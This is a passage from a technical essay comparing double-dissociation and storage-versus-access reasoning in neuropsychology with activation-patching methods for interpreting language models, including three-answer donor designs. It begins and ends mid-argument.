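Chance can still explain such a result, because researchers rarely pick two cases at random. A clinic that has seen 1,000 such patients has about a 7% chance of having seen at least one of each kind. Likewise, someone who tests every head in a model and reports the two with the most selective effects has to account for the size of the search.

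### Why size matters

Other network studies suggest that many of these reversals would disappear in larger systems. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) reviews experiments by Bullinaria and Chater in which networks learned both items that follow a rule and exceptions to it. In small networks, random damage produced convincing double dissociations between the two. In larger ones, only a single dissociation remained, in which damage impaired the exceptions more than the regular items.

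The explanation starts from how an output unit works. It adds up contributions from the hidden units,

$$S = \sum_j w_j a_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of hidden unit $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of its connection. The unit is on if $S$ is well above zero and off if it is well below. Bullinaria counts an output as correct when $S$ is at least 2.2 from zero on the right side. If $S$ consists of many small contributions, removing a random share of them shrinks it to about $\alpha S$, where $\alpha$ is the share that remains.

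Regular items support one another during training, so they end up further from the threshold. Suppose a regular item has $S = 10$ and an exception has $S = 5$. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the values are 4 and 2, and the network gets only the regular item right. At $\alpha = 0.2$, they are 2 and 1, and it gets both wrong. No value of $\alpha$ makes the network get the exception right and the regular item wrong. The share that remains acts as a single resource, so in a large enough network the monotonicity proof applies and a double dissociation is impossible.

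In a small network, one hidden unit's contribution to an output can be larger than the sum of all the contributions, because the others partly cancel it. Removing that unit can flip the output for one item and leave other items unchanged, so the unit behaves like a module. Bullinaria found many contributions this large with 30 hidden units and very few with 100. A network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units for its task before this problem goes away. Juola and Plunkett's network, which still made errors on its training words, may not have had that much spare capacity.

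Bullinaria sees no conflict with Plaut's result. Damage to either of Plaut's pathways produces a single dissociation, and the two dissociations go in opposite directions because the pathways contribute unequally to the two kinds of word. On this view, Plaut and Bullinaria disagree only about whether to call the pathways modules. This doesn't explain how damage to one pathway could produce both deficits, as Malharin and colleagues report. However, Plaut's hidden layer and his clean-up layer for meaning had only ten units each, so the reversals may come from the network's small size.

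Size doesn't fully protect against this, however. Bullinaria later produced a crossing in a fully distributed network by showing it the exceptions about 30 times as often as the regular items. The extra practice made up for irregularity, but the two factors took effect at different rates as the damage increased, so light damage mostly destroyed regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed exceptions. A full crossing needed both this careful balance and two types of damage, removing hidden units and removing connections. The balance is less contrived than it sounds, because languages tend to keep irregular forms only for frequent words.

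A network described by Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, breaks the rule in another way. It draws curves by repeatedly computing

$$x_{n+1} = \lambda\, x_n (1 - x_{n-1}).$$

The curve is a spiral when the feedback strength $\lambda$ is below 2 and a loop when it is above 2. The network uses 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. Damage that lowers the feedback by 5% turns 2.05 into about 1.95, so the network can still draw spirals but not loops. Damage that raises it by 5% has the opposite effect. Ganis and Chater spread the computation over groups of units so that no single unit has much influence, which makes the network as distributed as Bullinaria requires. The proof fails here because more feedback helps loops and harms spirals. They admit that one such network does not show that a large class of realistic networks would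 behave this way.

In a language model, a researcher can easily measure how much of the signal reaching the output, or a later head's query, comes from a given head, because the residual stream is a sum. The measurement is only approximate, since transformers rescale the stream before reading it. GPT-2 small has over a hundred million parameters, but a handful of name-mover heads write most of the answer in the indirect-object task. So a large model does not necessarily spread a function thinly enough for Bullinaria's argument to apply.

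### Real parts, wrong division

Besides suggesting parts that don't exist, a double dissociation can misidentify parts that do. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, describe an electrical circuit with two jobs. In repetition, it receives a stream of a's and b's and outputs each letter as it arrives. In rehearsal, it holds on to one letter and ignores the rest. They damaged its gates and wires in 30 ways, one at a time. Five lesions abolished only repetition, nine abolished only rehearsal, and sixteen abolished both.

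The circuit is a simple memory cell of seven logic gates, of the kind computers use to store one bit, although the obvious inference is that it has one module for repetition, one for rehearsal, and a switch between them. When its control signal is on, the input passes straight through to the output. When the signal is off, the circuit blocks the input and the output stays at its last value. At most, the circuit divides into gates that control whether the input gets in and gates that hold the current value, and repetition and rehearsal each use both groups.

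This division is close to the one between routing and content, but the double dissociation separates the tasks instead. A broken gate computes a different function rather than just having less of some resource, and Chater and Ganis note that a gate with two inputs could turn into any of 16 functions. Equally severe faults in one gate can therefore have very different effects on the two tasks. In a patching study, it is safer to define the outcomes by the proposed roles, such as following the donor's address or the donor's content, than to compare two tasks and assume that each corresponds to a role.

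*Functional localization and double dissociations* (Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, 2005) compared the behaviour of damaged networks with what their hidden units responded to before the damage. One network, with nine hidden units, had learned to judge four types of logical argument. Removing unit H5 caused errors only on the two types that use "if … then", and removing H6 caused errors only on arguments that use "not both", which is a very clean double dissociation when judged by behaviour alone.

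H6 did specialise in "not both". But H5 responded to both "not both" and "if … then", even though the network could judge "not both" arguments perfectly without it, so the network's behaviour showed only half of what H5 encoded. Medler and colleagues still found that selective deficits came from removing units with specialised responses, and that removing units with no interpretable role caused hardly any errors. Their networks were tiny, so single units may matter more than they would in a larger system. Patching studies should examine the activation directly as well as the effect of replacing it.

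### How much Davies's defence rescues

Davies accepts these results and denies that they refute the method. No science deduces its theories from its data, and for an inference to the best explanation the networks have only added more explanations to choose from. The relevant comparison is Bayes' theorem in the form

$$\frac{\Pr(T_2 \mid DD)}{\Pr(T_1 \mid DD)} = \frac{\Pr(DD \mid T_2)}{\Pr(DD \mid T_1)} \times \frac{\Pr(T_2)}{\Pr(T_1)},$$

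where $DD$ is the double dissociation, $T_2$ is a theory with two routes and $T_1$ is a theory with one. If a double dissociation is 25 times as probable on the two-route theory, it favours that theory strongly. But if other evidence had made the single route 100 times as probable beforehand, the single route remains four times as probable afterwards.

This answers the objection that a rival explanation is possible, because a rival has to make the result reasonably probable, and 1.3 in a million is very low. But calculating the ratio also requires the probability of the result under the two-route theory. Davies suggests estimating it by damaging a network that has one route for regular verbs and another for irregular ones, but gives no result. The ratio also depends on how researchers found the cases. For the clinic with 1,000 patients, the probability under the single-route theory is 7%,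 and since no probability exceeds one, the ratio can't be higher than about 14.

The electrical circuit is harder for Davies to accommodate. Its investigators could compare several arrangements of repetition and rehearsal modules, pick the best, and still be wrong because they had not thought of the correct explanation. In practice, Chater's conclusion is close to Davies's. Each result has to be judged on its merits, together with other evidence, and even a single dissociation can be powerful if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. Both undermine the idea that a double dissociation deserves special trust because of its form.

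### Control interventions and rival models

Researchers who study language models can estimate the probabilities that neuropsychologists have to guess. The simplest way is to repeat the experiment with random interventions that match the original in the number of heads, their layers, and the size of the change. Plotting the two outcomes of each control against each other shows whether the chosen heads are unusual. If none of $n$ random controls matches their effect, the true rate of such effects is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A hundred controls can therefore only show that the rate is below about 3%, which means little if the researcher found the heads by searching through thousands of combinations. When the sets are small, a researcher can test every combination instead of sampling. GPT-2 small, for example, has only 10,296 pairs of heads.

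A scatter plot of all the heads is also more informative than a published pair of the two most extreme ones, because it shows how common each dissociation is relative to its reverse. Plunkett and Bandelow argue that a single route tends to make one dissociation much more common than the other, as in their ratio of 126 to 1, whereas separate routes give no reason to expect such an imbalance.

Controls for the search itself need a different design. Juola and Plunkett remark that random damage could separate any two groups of words, even a group as arbitrary as "words with even parity". A researcher comparing two sets of prompts can regroup them by something irrelevant, such as whether they have an even number of letters, and run the same search for selective heads. If the search finds dissociations of similar size for many such divisions, the original one is not evidence of specialisation.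 Testing the selected heads on new prompts also helps, but rerunning the same prompts doesn't, because a network with fixed weights will reproduce an accidental dissociation exactly.

One could test whether a system without the proposed parts could have produced the table by comparing two groups of small transformers. The first group would be trained so that finding an item and copying it are separate by design, and the second, the rivals, so that they are not. After the same interventions on both groups, the share of each that produces the full table gives the two probabilities in Davies's ratio. The rivals should include cases like Plaut's, where two components serve both functions unequally, and cases like the loops and spirals, where one quantity helps one outcome and harms the other.

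Patching has another advantage over damage when the outcome is a particular answer. In the box example, random disruption could easily make the model read the wrong box and answer "key", so this column of the table needs a base rate from the controls. Random disruption is much less likely to produce "ring", a word that appears only in the donor prompt.

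## Damaged store or blocked access: the same problem in patients

Since the 1870s, neurologists have tried to tell whether a patient has lost a word or still has it but cannot retrieve it. At first they asked whether an injury had destroyed a centre in the brain or the nerve fibres between two centres. In the 1970s, psychologists began asking a similar question about knowledge, using behavioural tests that do not require knowing where the damage is.

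### Damage to a centre and damage to the fibres

Carl Wernicke, a German neurologist, proposed in 1874 that speech depends on two areas of the left hemisphere. The one in the temporal lobe, which now bears Wernicke's name, stores the sounds of words, and people need it to understand speech. Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, stores the movements that produce words. Repeating a word aloud takes both areas and the fibres between them, so a failure to repeat doesn't show which of these an injury has damaged. The patient's other abilities do:

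| Damage | Understanding | Fluent speech | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wernicke's area | Lost | Kept, with many wrong words | Lost |
| Broca's area | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| The fibres between them | Kept | Kept, with errors | Lost |

The last row describes conduction aphasia. In *Disconnexion Syndromes in Animals and Man* (1965), Norman Geschwind, the American neurologist who revived Wernicke's approach, gives the example of a patient who hears the word "president" and answers "I know who that is—Kennedy", but can't repeat the word. The patient clearly understands it. Ludwig Lichtheim added a centre for concepts to Wernicke's scheme, and his diagram, which *Dissociated repetition deficits in aphasia* reproduces, also predicts a contrasting disorder. Patients whose fibres from concepts to speech movements are cut should be able to repeat what they hear but say little of their own accord.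 Together, the two disorders form a double dissociation between connections rather than centres.

Correct answers need to be interpreted as carefully as errors. Many of Geschwind's patients could repeat "seventy-eight" but not shorter, ordinary words. One turned "fifty-five per cent" into "fifty-five progum", and another said "fifty" for "one-half". Geschwind doubted that numbers have their own fibres. More likely, the patients understood what they heard and responded with an association, which for a number is usually the number itself. One patient, asked to repeat their own surname, listed the first names of the family's brothers before saying it. If the patient had gone through the names silently, the answer would have looked like normal repetition. Such patients found nonsense syllables especially hard, as this explanation predicts, because nonsense syllables have few associations.

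Damage to a centre can also produce the pattern in the last row. Karl Kleist described a patient who had lost so much of the left temporal speech area that severe problems with understanding seemed inevitable, but who had conduction aphasia instead. Kleist proposed that the right temporal lobe had taken over understanding, but the injury had cut its route to Broca's area. Geschwind accepted this explanation for some cases. But in another of Kleist's four cases, the damage was mostly in deep fibres and hardly touched the temporal speech area, which fits Wernicke's account better.

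Researchers still disagree about which fibres matter. Wernicke first placed them in the insula, a fold of cortex between the two areas, but autopsies didn't confirm this. Geschwind favoured the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle that arches from the temporal to the frontal lobe, and a lesion analysis in *Sensory-to-motor integration during auditory repetition* supports that choice. But *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory* finds very little evidence that fibre damage alone can cause the syndrome, and notes that lesions confined to the arcuate fasciculus have only mild effects.

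Two more recent studies point to the region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. In patients with a degenerative language disease, *Anatomical evidence of an indirect pathway for word repetition* linked poor repetition to shrinkage of the cortex there and of an indirect pathway through it, but not to shrinkage of the direct fibres between the two speech areas. In stroke patients, *Isolating the white matter circuitry of the dorsal language stream* found that short connections between the parietal and temporal lobes were essential for predicting repetition. So conduction aphasia may still be a disconnection, but it probably doesn't come from losing a single pathway between two centres.

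### Reading loss with preserved writing

Jules Dejerine applied the same reasoning to reading in 1892. He proposed that the left angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe, stores the visual forms of words, which people use both to read and to spell. Destroying this store should abolish both reading and writing, while cutting it off from vision should abolish only reading, a condition called pure alexia. According to *Assessing higher-order visual functions*, pure alexia is usually caused by an injury that blinds the right half of the visual field and extends into the fibres that carry visual information across from the right hemisphere. *An Eye Movement Study on the Role of the Visual Field Defect* reports that even patients with a milder form often can't recognise words they wrote a few minutes earlier.

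Neurologists now think that the brain processes strings of letters on their way from the eye to the store, rather than passively transmitting an image. This processing happens in the visual word form area, on the underside of the left temporal lobe. Some of the evidence that the area's inputs matter comes from surgery. *Converting sounds to meaning with ventral semantic language networks* describes operations on seven patients. Those who lost the rear part of the tract leading to this area developed pure alexia, while damage to the front part disrupted reading only temporarily. In *White matter disconnectivity fingerprints causally linked to dissociated forms of alexia*, Ng, Moritz-Gasser and colleagues (2021) stimulated the brains of patients with tumours close to the area and found that different reading disorders went with different patterns of disconnection.

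Damage to the word form area itself raises a harder problem. If the area stores word forms, then by Dejerine's reasoning its loss should impair writing too. *Cognitive and neuroanatomical assessment of alexia and agraphia in Japanese* reports that Japanese readers with this damage lose the ability to both read and write kanji, because they can't recall the characters. Yet pure alexia, in which writing is largely preserved, usually follows damage to the same part of the brain. This may be because people who write with an alphabet can spell many words from their sounds, which is much harder to do with kanji. So unless writing requires stored word forms, preserved writing isn't good evidence that they have survived.

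The distinction between centres and fibres is also hard to apply to real injuries. Silveri (2025), in *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, points out that strokes almost always damage white matter as well as cortex. Dell'Acqua and Catani (2015), in *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to HM*, argue that even three famous cases need reappraisal as disconnections, including that of HM, whose memory loss neuropsychologists had long attributed to the missing parts of his temporal lobes.

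### One object, several responses

Geschwind got around this by testing the same item through several kinds of response. A patient he and Edith Kaplan had described in 1962 couldn't name objects placed in the left hand, and called a coin a "cigarette lighter". But the patient could then draw the object with the left hand, or pick it out of a group by touch or sight. The right hemisphere, which receives touch from the left hand, had evidently identified the object, but this information didn't reach the speech area on the left. Geschwind concluded that "recognition" is not a single step that a patient either has or lacks, and that an examiner should record which responses the patient can still make to which stimuli.

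The responses have to be independent of one another, and it isn't always obvious whether they are. Another patient could match colours perfectly but not name them. Asked to pick up all the red chips, the patient also picked up the chips of one shade of green. The patient then separated the red chips from the green ones without trouble, and so could see the difference. Geschwind inferred that the patient had silently named each chip while sorting, so the supposedly non-verbal test had depended on the damaged ability to name.

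### The criteria for lost and inaccessible knowledge

In 1975, Warrington described three patients who were gradually losing their knowledge of objects and words. They probably had what neurologists now call semantic dementia. Silveri recounts that they lost specific knowledge before general knowledge, so a patient might still know that a canary is an animal after forgetting that it is yellow. Other abilities, including memory for events, were intact, and the overall pattern looked like damage to a store of knowledge.

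In 1979 Warrington and Shallice described a different kind of patient, AR, who couldn't read many written words but could often tell which category they belonged to. A spoken hint often enabled AR to read the word after all, which suggested that the knowledge was intact and hard to reach. From such contrasts Warrington, Shallice and their colleagues developed a set of criteria, including these:

| Test | If the knowledge is lost | If access is blocked |
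|---|---|---|
| Test the same items again | The same items fail | Different items fail |
| Compare common and rare words | Rare words suffer more | Little difference |
| Give a hint or a related word first | No help | Often helps |
| Wait longer between trials | No help | Helps |

The reasoning behind the first test is that an item missing from the store should fail every time. Suppose a patient fails to name 40 of 100 pictures in each of two sessions. If the 40 names are gone, the same 40 pictures fail twice. If every picture has a 40% chance of failing on each occasion, only about 16 do. But some words are harder than others, and this alone produces some consistency. If half the pictures fail with a probability of 0.7 and half with a probability of 0.1, the average is still 40%, and the expected number that fail twice is

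$$50 \times 0.7^2 + 50 \times 0.1^2 = 25.$$

Guessing has the opposite effect. If the patient has to choose the right picture from five, one lost word in five will seem to be known.

*Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* reports that three patients with semantic dementia made errors on the same items in naming and in matching by meaning. Patients with semantic aphasia, which typically follows a stroke, are much less consistent, both between tasks and within a single task. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* describes them as similar to the classical access patients.

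If frequent use makes a memory more robust, damage to the store should remove rare words first, while a fault in retrieval should affect all words alike. *The contribution of executive control to semantic cognition* found strong frequency effects in semantic dementia and little effect in semantic aphasia. But it explains the second result differently. Common words have more associations, so a person has more irrelevant ones to suppress, and this may cancel the advantage of a stronger memory.

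A hint can help someone find a word they still know, as it does for patient AR, but it can't bring back a word that is gone. *The semantic storage loss score* describes a clinical test for this loss that uses 64 pictures. If a patient can't name the ostrich, the examiner says "os" as a hint. A separate test asks the patient to match the word to a picture. Someone who has lost the concept should fail to name the ostrich even with the hint, and should fail the matching test too. *Modeling the Mental Lexicon as Part of Long-Term and Working Memory* notes that a hint may also fail because the person never learned the word.

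The test of timing assumes that retrieving a word leaves the system briefly unresponsive, or refractory. In 1983, Warrington and Rosaleen McCarthy described VER, a patient who could hardly speak after a stroke but could match spoken words to objects. VER did better when the examiner waited longer between trials, which wouldn't have helped if the words had been lost. Later studies test patients on the same few items repeatedly. In *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia*, patients with semantic aphasia got worse from round to round, with both words and pictures. If a patient reliably gets an item right in the first round and wrong in a later one, the item was still stored at the start.

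### Rapp and Caramazza's objection

Rapp and Caramazza (1993), in *On the Distinction Between Deficits of Access and Deficits of Storage*, argued that all such criteria are "theory-laden". They follow only from a definite account of how the mind stores and retrieves knowledge, which nobody had provided.

A patient with a complete disconnection fails the hint test just as a patient with a damaged store does. The patient who misnamed objects in the left hand generally couldn't choose the right name when the examiners offered several, although the right hemisphere had identified the object. Geschwind explained that choosing the name requires at least some connection between the two sites. The effect of word frequency is ambiguous too, because several theories of reading attribute it to retrieval, with readers needing less evidence to recognise common words.

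In a study of three patients with semantic dementia, researchers took pictures that the patients could still name and flashed them for 300 or 20 milliseconds. The shorter exposure reduced correct answers much more than in a comparison group with Alzheimer's disease. The researchers concluded that the patients had an access disorder as well as a loss of knowledge. But patients might also need a longer look at a picture if the memory itself is weakened, and the experiment can't rule this out without a theory of how weakened memories behave.

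Stephen Gotts and David Plaut published such a theory in 2002, in the form of a neural network. In the brain, a connection between neurons weakens for a short time after use, and chemical signals called neuromodulators normally limit this weakening. Gotts and Plaut reproduced the storage pattern by damaging the network's connections, and the access pattern by disturbing the neuromodulation. A much simpler formula captures the role of timing. Let $w$ be the strength of the connections that encode a word and $t$ the time since their last use, and suppose the patient succeeds when

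$$w\,(1 - d\,e^{-t/\tau}) > \theta.$$

Here $d$ is the amount of weakening after use, $\tau$ sets the speed of recovery, and $\theta$ is the signal needed for a correct answer. With $\tau = 5$ seconds and $\theta = 0.6$, the signal is:

| Case | $w$ | $d$ | After 1 second | After 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.75 (correct) | 0.96 (correct) |
| Excessive weakening after use | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.43 (wrong) | 0.91 (correct) |
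| Severe damage to the store | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.38 (wrong) | 0.48 (wrong) |
| Mild damage to the store | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.53 (wrong) | 0.67 (correct) |

The second and third cases behave as the criterion predicts. In the fourth, only the store is damaged, yet waiting helps. So even with a known mechanism, a single criterion can mislead when the damage is mild, and using several together is safer.

Later reviews support the existence of access deficits more firmly than any explanation of them. In *Language in developmental and acquired disorders* (2013), Mirman describes a review of access deficits written with Britt. They presented the evidence before the theories because they considered it indisputable that there are at least two kinds of deficit, although theory had lagged behind the findings. More than a decade later, *Evaluating semantic control with transcranial magnetic stimulation* concludes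 that none of the four main accounts of access deficits explains all the behaviour.

Part of the difficulty may be that "access" covers several faults. Some patients have trouble only with spoken or written words, while others also have trouble with pictures. *Effect of Lexical-Semantic Cues during Real-Time Sentence Processing in Aphasia* describes a double dissociation, reported by Nozari in 2019, in which one patient activated the meaning of the target word too weakly and the other failed to suppress its competitors. We could say that both have poor access to an intact store, but they would need different explanations.

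### Several questions and a missing cue

Two of the criteria have no useful equivalent in a language model. Repeating a prompt adds nothing when the weights are fixed, and a rest between trials makes no difference because each separate run starts afresh. The criteria that involve testing an item in several ways and supplying a cue carry over much better.

In the earlier prompt, the red box holds a coin and the blue box a key. Suppose a researcher ablates a component and the model can no longer answer correctly when asked what is in the red box. With the ablation still in place, the researcher can ask which box holds the coin, or whether the red box holds a coin or a key. If the model answers these correctly, the link between the coin and the box is still available somewhere. It need not be at the ablated location, because the model can also recover the link from the original words in the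 prompt, much as a patient can spell a word from its sound. If the model fails every question, the link may be gone, or the questions may share a later step that the ablation damaged, just as naming and colour sorting shared a damaged step in Geschwind's patient.

When giving a cue, a researcher can do something clinicians can't: supply the exact signal that is missing according to the access account. If the ablation has destroyed the pointer to the red box, the researcher can copy the query of the object-lookup head from an undamaged run into the damaged one. If the model then answers "coin", the stored link has probably survived.

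The cue must not contain the answer, though. "Os" gives away part of "ostrich", and a query from an undamaged run on the same prompt might contain some trace of "coin". A better donor is a prompt in which the red box, in the same position, holds a ring. The answer "coin" must then come from the recipient, whereas "ring" would mean that the answer came from the cue. If the model produces neither word, the result is much weaker evidence, because the link may be lost or the model may need another signal that the researcher did not restore. Similarly, offering the right name did not help the patient whose speech area was cut off from the left hand.

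## Choosing donor inputs so that each hypothesis predicts a different answer

Giving the donor prompt its own contents also helps when patching undamaged models, because the usual choice of donor leaves it unclear where the answer came from.

### Why two answers are not enough

Researchers usually choose a donor that differs from the recipient in one detail, and measure how far the patch moves the model from the recipient's answer to the donor's. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses the score

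$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{recipient}}}{\ell_{\text{donor}} - \ell_{\text{recipient}}},$$

where $\ell$ is the logit of the donor's answer in each run. The score is 0 if the patch has no effect, and 1 if it raises this logit to its level in the donor run.

In the box example, the donor and recipient prompts could both put a coin in the red box and a key in the blue one, with the recipient asking about the red box and the donor asking about the blue one. Suppose patching the residual stream at the last token changes the answer from "coin" to "key". The patched vector may contain the word "key", or it may contain a pointer to the blue box, which later layers use to fetch "key". Both hypotheses predict the same score, so more prompts of this kind won't distinguish them.

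Changing the donor's contents does help. If the donor's blue box holds a lamp, a vector that contains the answer should produce "lamp". A pointer should still produce "key", because it leads to the blue box in the recipient prompt. "Coin" would mean the patch had no effect. "Key" is now a third answer, which the unpatched model doesn't give for either prompt. He and Wu use the term "hybrid answer" for an answer that combines donor and recipient information in this way.

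### One swapped message, three possible answers

He and Wu wanted to find out which part of a network does the computing when its parts exchange messages. They trained AFGW, a language model with 6.9 million parameters, on short lists of facts about who holds which object and where each person is. One module reads only the holders, another reads only the locations, and two more have no facts to read. The modules go through four rounds for each word of the answer. In each round, a module queries its own list, based partly on the latest broadcast, and writes a message. A mixture of these messages becomes the next broadcast, which is the only connection between modules. To answer "Where is the football?", the location module needs information from the holder module.

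In the recipient, the football is with Jeff, who is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The experiment runs the model on the recipient but replaces the holder module's message with its message from the donor run. Let $H$ give the holder of an object and $L$ the location of a person, with subscripts for recipient and donor. The three accounts then predict three different answers:

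| What happens to the donor's message | Computation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The location module ignores it | $L_r(H_r(\text{football}))$ | room |
| It contains the donor's answer, which the location module relays | $L_d(H_d(\text{football}))$ | kitchen |
| It identifies the holder, whom the location module looks up in its own list | $L_r(H_d(\text{football}))$ | hospital |

An ordinary donor would change only who holds the football. In that case $L_d = L_r$, and the last two accounts both predict "hospital".

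Before swapping messages, He and Wu checked that the models needed the broadcast. Their four main models correctly answered 98% of the questions that require both lists. Switching the broadcast off reduced this to between 21% and 27%, but lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points on questions that require only one list. This test can't distinguish relaying from looking up, because both need the broadcast.

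After the swap, the models gave the hybrid answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, the donor's answer in 1.0%, and the recipient's answer in 0.7%. Without the swap, they gave the hybrid answer in 0.4% of cases. Replacing a message with itself changed nothing, and neither did replacing the message from the final round, which no module reads.

### Trying the test on networks with a known computation

A 97% result would mean little if the test gave the hybrid answer for every network, so He and Wu built two kinds of small reference network. In one, the receiver gets only the sender's message, so the sender has to compute the answer. In the other, the sender passes on information about the person, and the receiver looks that person up in its own list. They trained each kind twice, and all four networks answered every question correctly but got most questions wrong with the channel switched off. The swap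 produced the donor's answer in all 2,048 cases for the networks where the sender computes the answer, and the hybrid answer in all 2,048 cases for the networks where the receiver looks it up.

The architecture of these networks fixes where the computation happens. A harder comparison uses two models with the same architecture but different training data. In each model, the holder module can read both lists, so it could work out the answer and send it. He and Wu trained one model with the location module's records replaced by random ones, which left the holder module as the only reliable source. They then tested both models with intact records.

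An ordinary patch moved both models to the donor's answer in 512 of 512 cases. With a three-answer donor and the same recipients, the first model gave the donor's answer every time and the second gave the hybrid answer every time. Scrambling the records in only a quarter of the training examples made models relay in 428 to 512 of 512 cases, so the ordinary patch would miss a difference that arises easily.

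A donor's message can also have no effect. In a similar model trained by He and Wu, a single module reads all the facts. The model answered every question, and inserting the donor's broadcast in all four rounds changed none of 2,048 outputs.

### How the message changes the answer

The hybrid answer implies that the location module combined the message with its own list, but not how. The message could change the module's query, so that it looks up Bill instead of Jeff. It could also enter the module's internal state directly and influence the answer from there. To separate these routes, He and Wu recorded the module's queries with and without the swap, and tested all four combinations:

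| Broadcast | Location module's queries | Hybrid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.4% |
| With the donor's message | As changed by that message | 97.2% |
| With the donor's message | Restored to the original | 0.4% |
| Original | As changed by the donor's message | 97.2% |

Restoring the original queries brought back the complete original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, although the direct route stayed open. Installing only the changed queries reproduced the output of the full swap in 2,047 cases. The experiment needs both tests because the effect could have required both the donor's message and the changed queries. In that case, restoring the original queries would have removed the effect, but installing the changed queries alone would not have produced it.

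A change in the queries might still steer the model away from Jeff without pointing to a particular person. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small left this ambiguity because a sentence with two names has only one alternative. Here there are four people, so He and Wu used a second donor, in which a third person, Cara, holds the football, and installed only the queries that its message produced. The models gave Cara's location in the recipient in 572 of 586 cases, so the queries identified a person to look up. Random changes to the queries of the same size as the restoration left 93% to 97% of the original effect in place.

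The last of the four tests checks whether several modules can use the same message. In a separate version of the model, one module stores who holds each object, and three others store people's locations, colours and access rights. After a single message was swapped, all three gave their own hybrid answers in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without the swap. The three never jointly copied the donor's answers in the 1,024 cases.

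### A code that serves as payload and then as pointer

He and Wu knew which message to replace because they had designed the channel. In an ordinary language model, a researcher has to find the layers where a pointer exists. Prakash and colleagues did this for Llama-3-70B, using stories about two characters who fill containers without seeing each other. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee".

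Their proposed algorithm gives each character, object and drink an ordering code, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. The model then performs two lookbacks:

1. The codes for Carla and the cup form an address at the word "coffee", next to the drink's own code, "second". The same two codes reach the last token by way of the question and form a pointer. The pointer matches the address, and the last token retrieves the payload, the code "second".
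2. The code "second" now acts as a pointer. It matches the address of the second drink, and the last token retrieves the word "coffee".

The drink's code is the payload of the first lookback and the pointer of the second, so it counts as retrieved content in the first and as routing information in the second.

To test the second lookback, Prakash and colleagues used a donor story with the order reversed and new drinks. Carla fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle. The answer to the same question is now "tea", the first drink. They copied the residual stream at the last token from the donor to the recipient, one layer at a time, in 80 pairs of stories. Patches in layers 34 to 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the recipient's story and the contents of the other container. Patches after layer 56 changed it to "tea" in all 80 cases. The vector therefore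 carries a pointer in the earlier layers and the retrieved word in the later ones, and the retrieval probably happens between layers 52 and 56.

"Beer" is the only other drink in the recipient, so a patch that only suppressed "coffee" could have the same effect. Stories with three characters leave two wrong drinks to choose from. Prakash and colleagues found evidence for the same mechanism in such stories, but tested these only in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B.

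The algorithm also explains why some patches don't change the answer. Copying the ordering codes of the characters and objects from a story that introduces them in reverse order left the answer at "coffee". The model copies these codes into both the address and the pointer, so the patch changes both and they still match. When the researchers held the activations at the drink words fixed, only the pointer changed, and patches in layers 20 to 34 switched the answer to "beer".

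A related gap appeared in stories that say whether one character can see the other. Patching the sentence about visibility changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the later tokens changed it only after layer 31. Neither patch worked alone between these two ranges, but patching both sets of tokens together worked from layer 10 onwards. Prakash and colleagues attribute the gap to a pointer and an address that no longer match. They could not determine exactly what this lookback retrieves, because stories with two characters do not separate the possibilities.

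### Request patching

A coarser form of the three-answer design had already appeared in 2023, in *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025). Variengien and Winsor divided each prompt into a context $C$, such as a story set in Valencia, and a request $R$, such as a question about the city, so that the correct answer is $R(C)$. They copied the residual stream at the last token from a donor prompt to a recipient prompt and tracked three answers: the recipient's, $R_r(C_r)$; the donor's, $R_d(C_d)$; and the answer to the donor's request in the recipient's context, $R_d(C_r)$.

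In Pythia-2.8b, patches before layer 13 did not change the answer, and patches after layer 27 mostly produced the donor's answer. With patches at layers 15 and 16, the model gave a hybrid answer, responding to the donor's question from the recipient's story as accurately as it answers questions without a patch. Variengien and Winsor call this request patching. They tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters on 15 sets of prompts, and kept the 106 combinations in which the model could solve the task reliably. In 98 of these, a patch at the best layer gave the hybrid answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives the correct one. Request patching also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other. The main exception was a simple pattern-copying task in the larger models.

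The count of 98 may be slightly too high. Variengien and Winsor drew donors and recipients at random, so some pairs presumably made the same request, which makes the hybrid answer the same as the recipient's own. Their accuracy measure corrects for these chance matches, but the probability measure used for the count does not. Request patching also does not show what form the request takes. The vector could describe what to look for ("the city") or give the position of the item that fills that role in the donor's story. Stories that mention the city and the main character in different orders would distinguish the two possibilities.

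### Building the inputs

The three designs suggest a general procedure:

1. List the hypotheses about what the location carries and how later computation uses it. Include the possibility that the patch has no effect.
2. Write each hypothesis as a small algorithm, and work out its answer for every pair of donor and recipient.
3. Discard every pair for which two hypotheses give the same answer.
4. Add donors that should leave the answer unchanged.
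5. Run the patches and count each predicted answer separately, with another category for everything else.

The second step is possible only if the donor's question or pointer has a valid answer in the recipient. Variengien and Winsor required every request in a task to fit every context. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition in locating circuits and variables, requires for success that intervening on the model component have the same effect as intervening on the variable in the algorithm.

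Discarding pairs can remove a large part of the data. Suppose donor and recipient each assign $n$ objects to $n$ people and $n$ people to $n$ places at random. The holder differs between them with probability $(n-1)/n$. The donor's answer then differs from both of the others with probability $(n-2)/n$, so the share of usable pairs is

$$\frac{(n-1)(n-2)}{n^2}.$$

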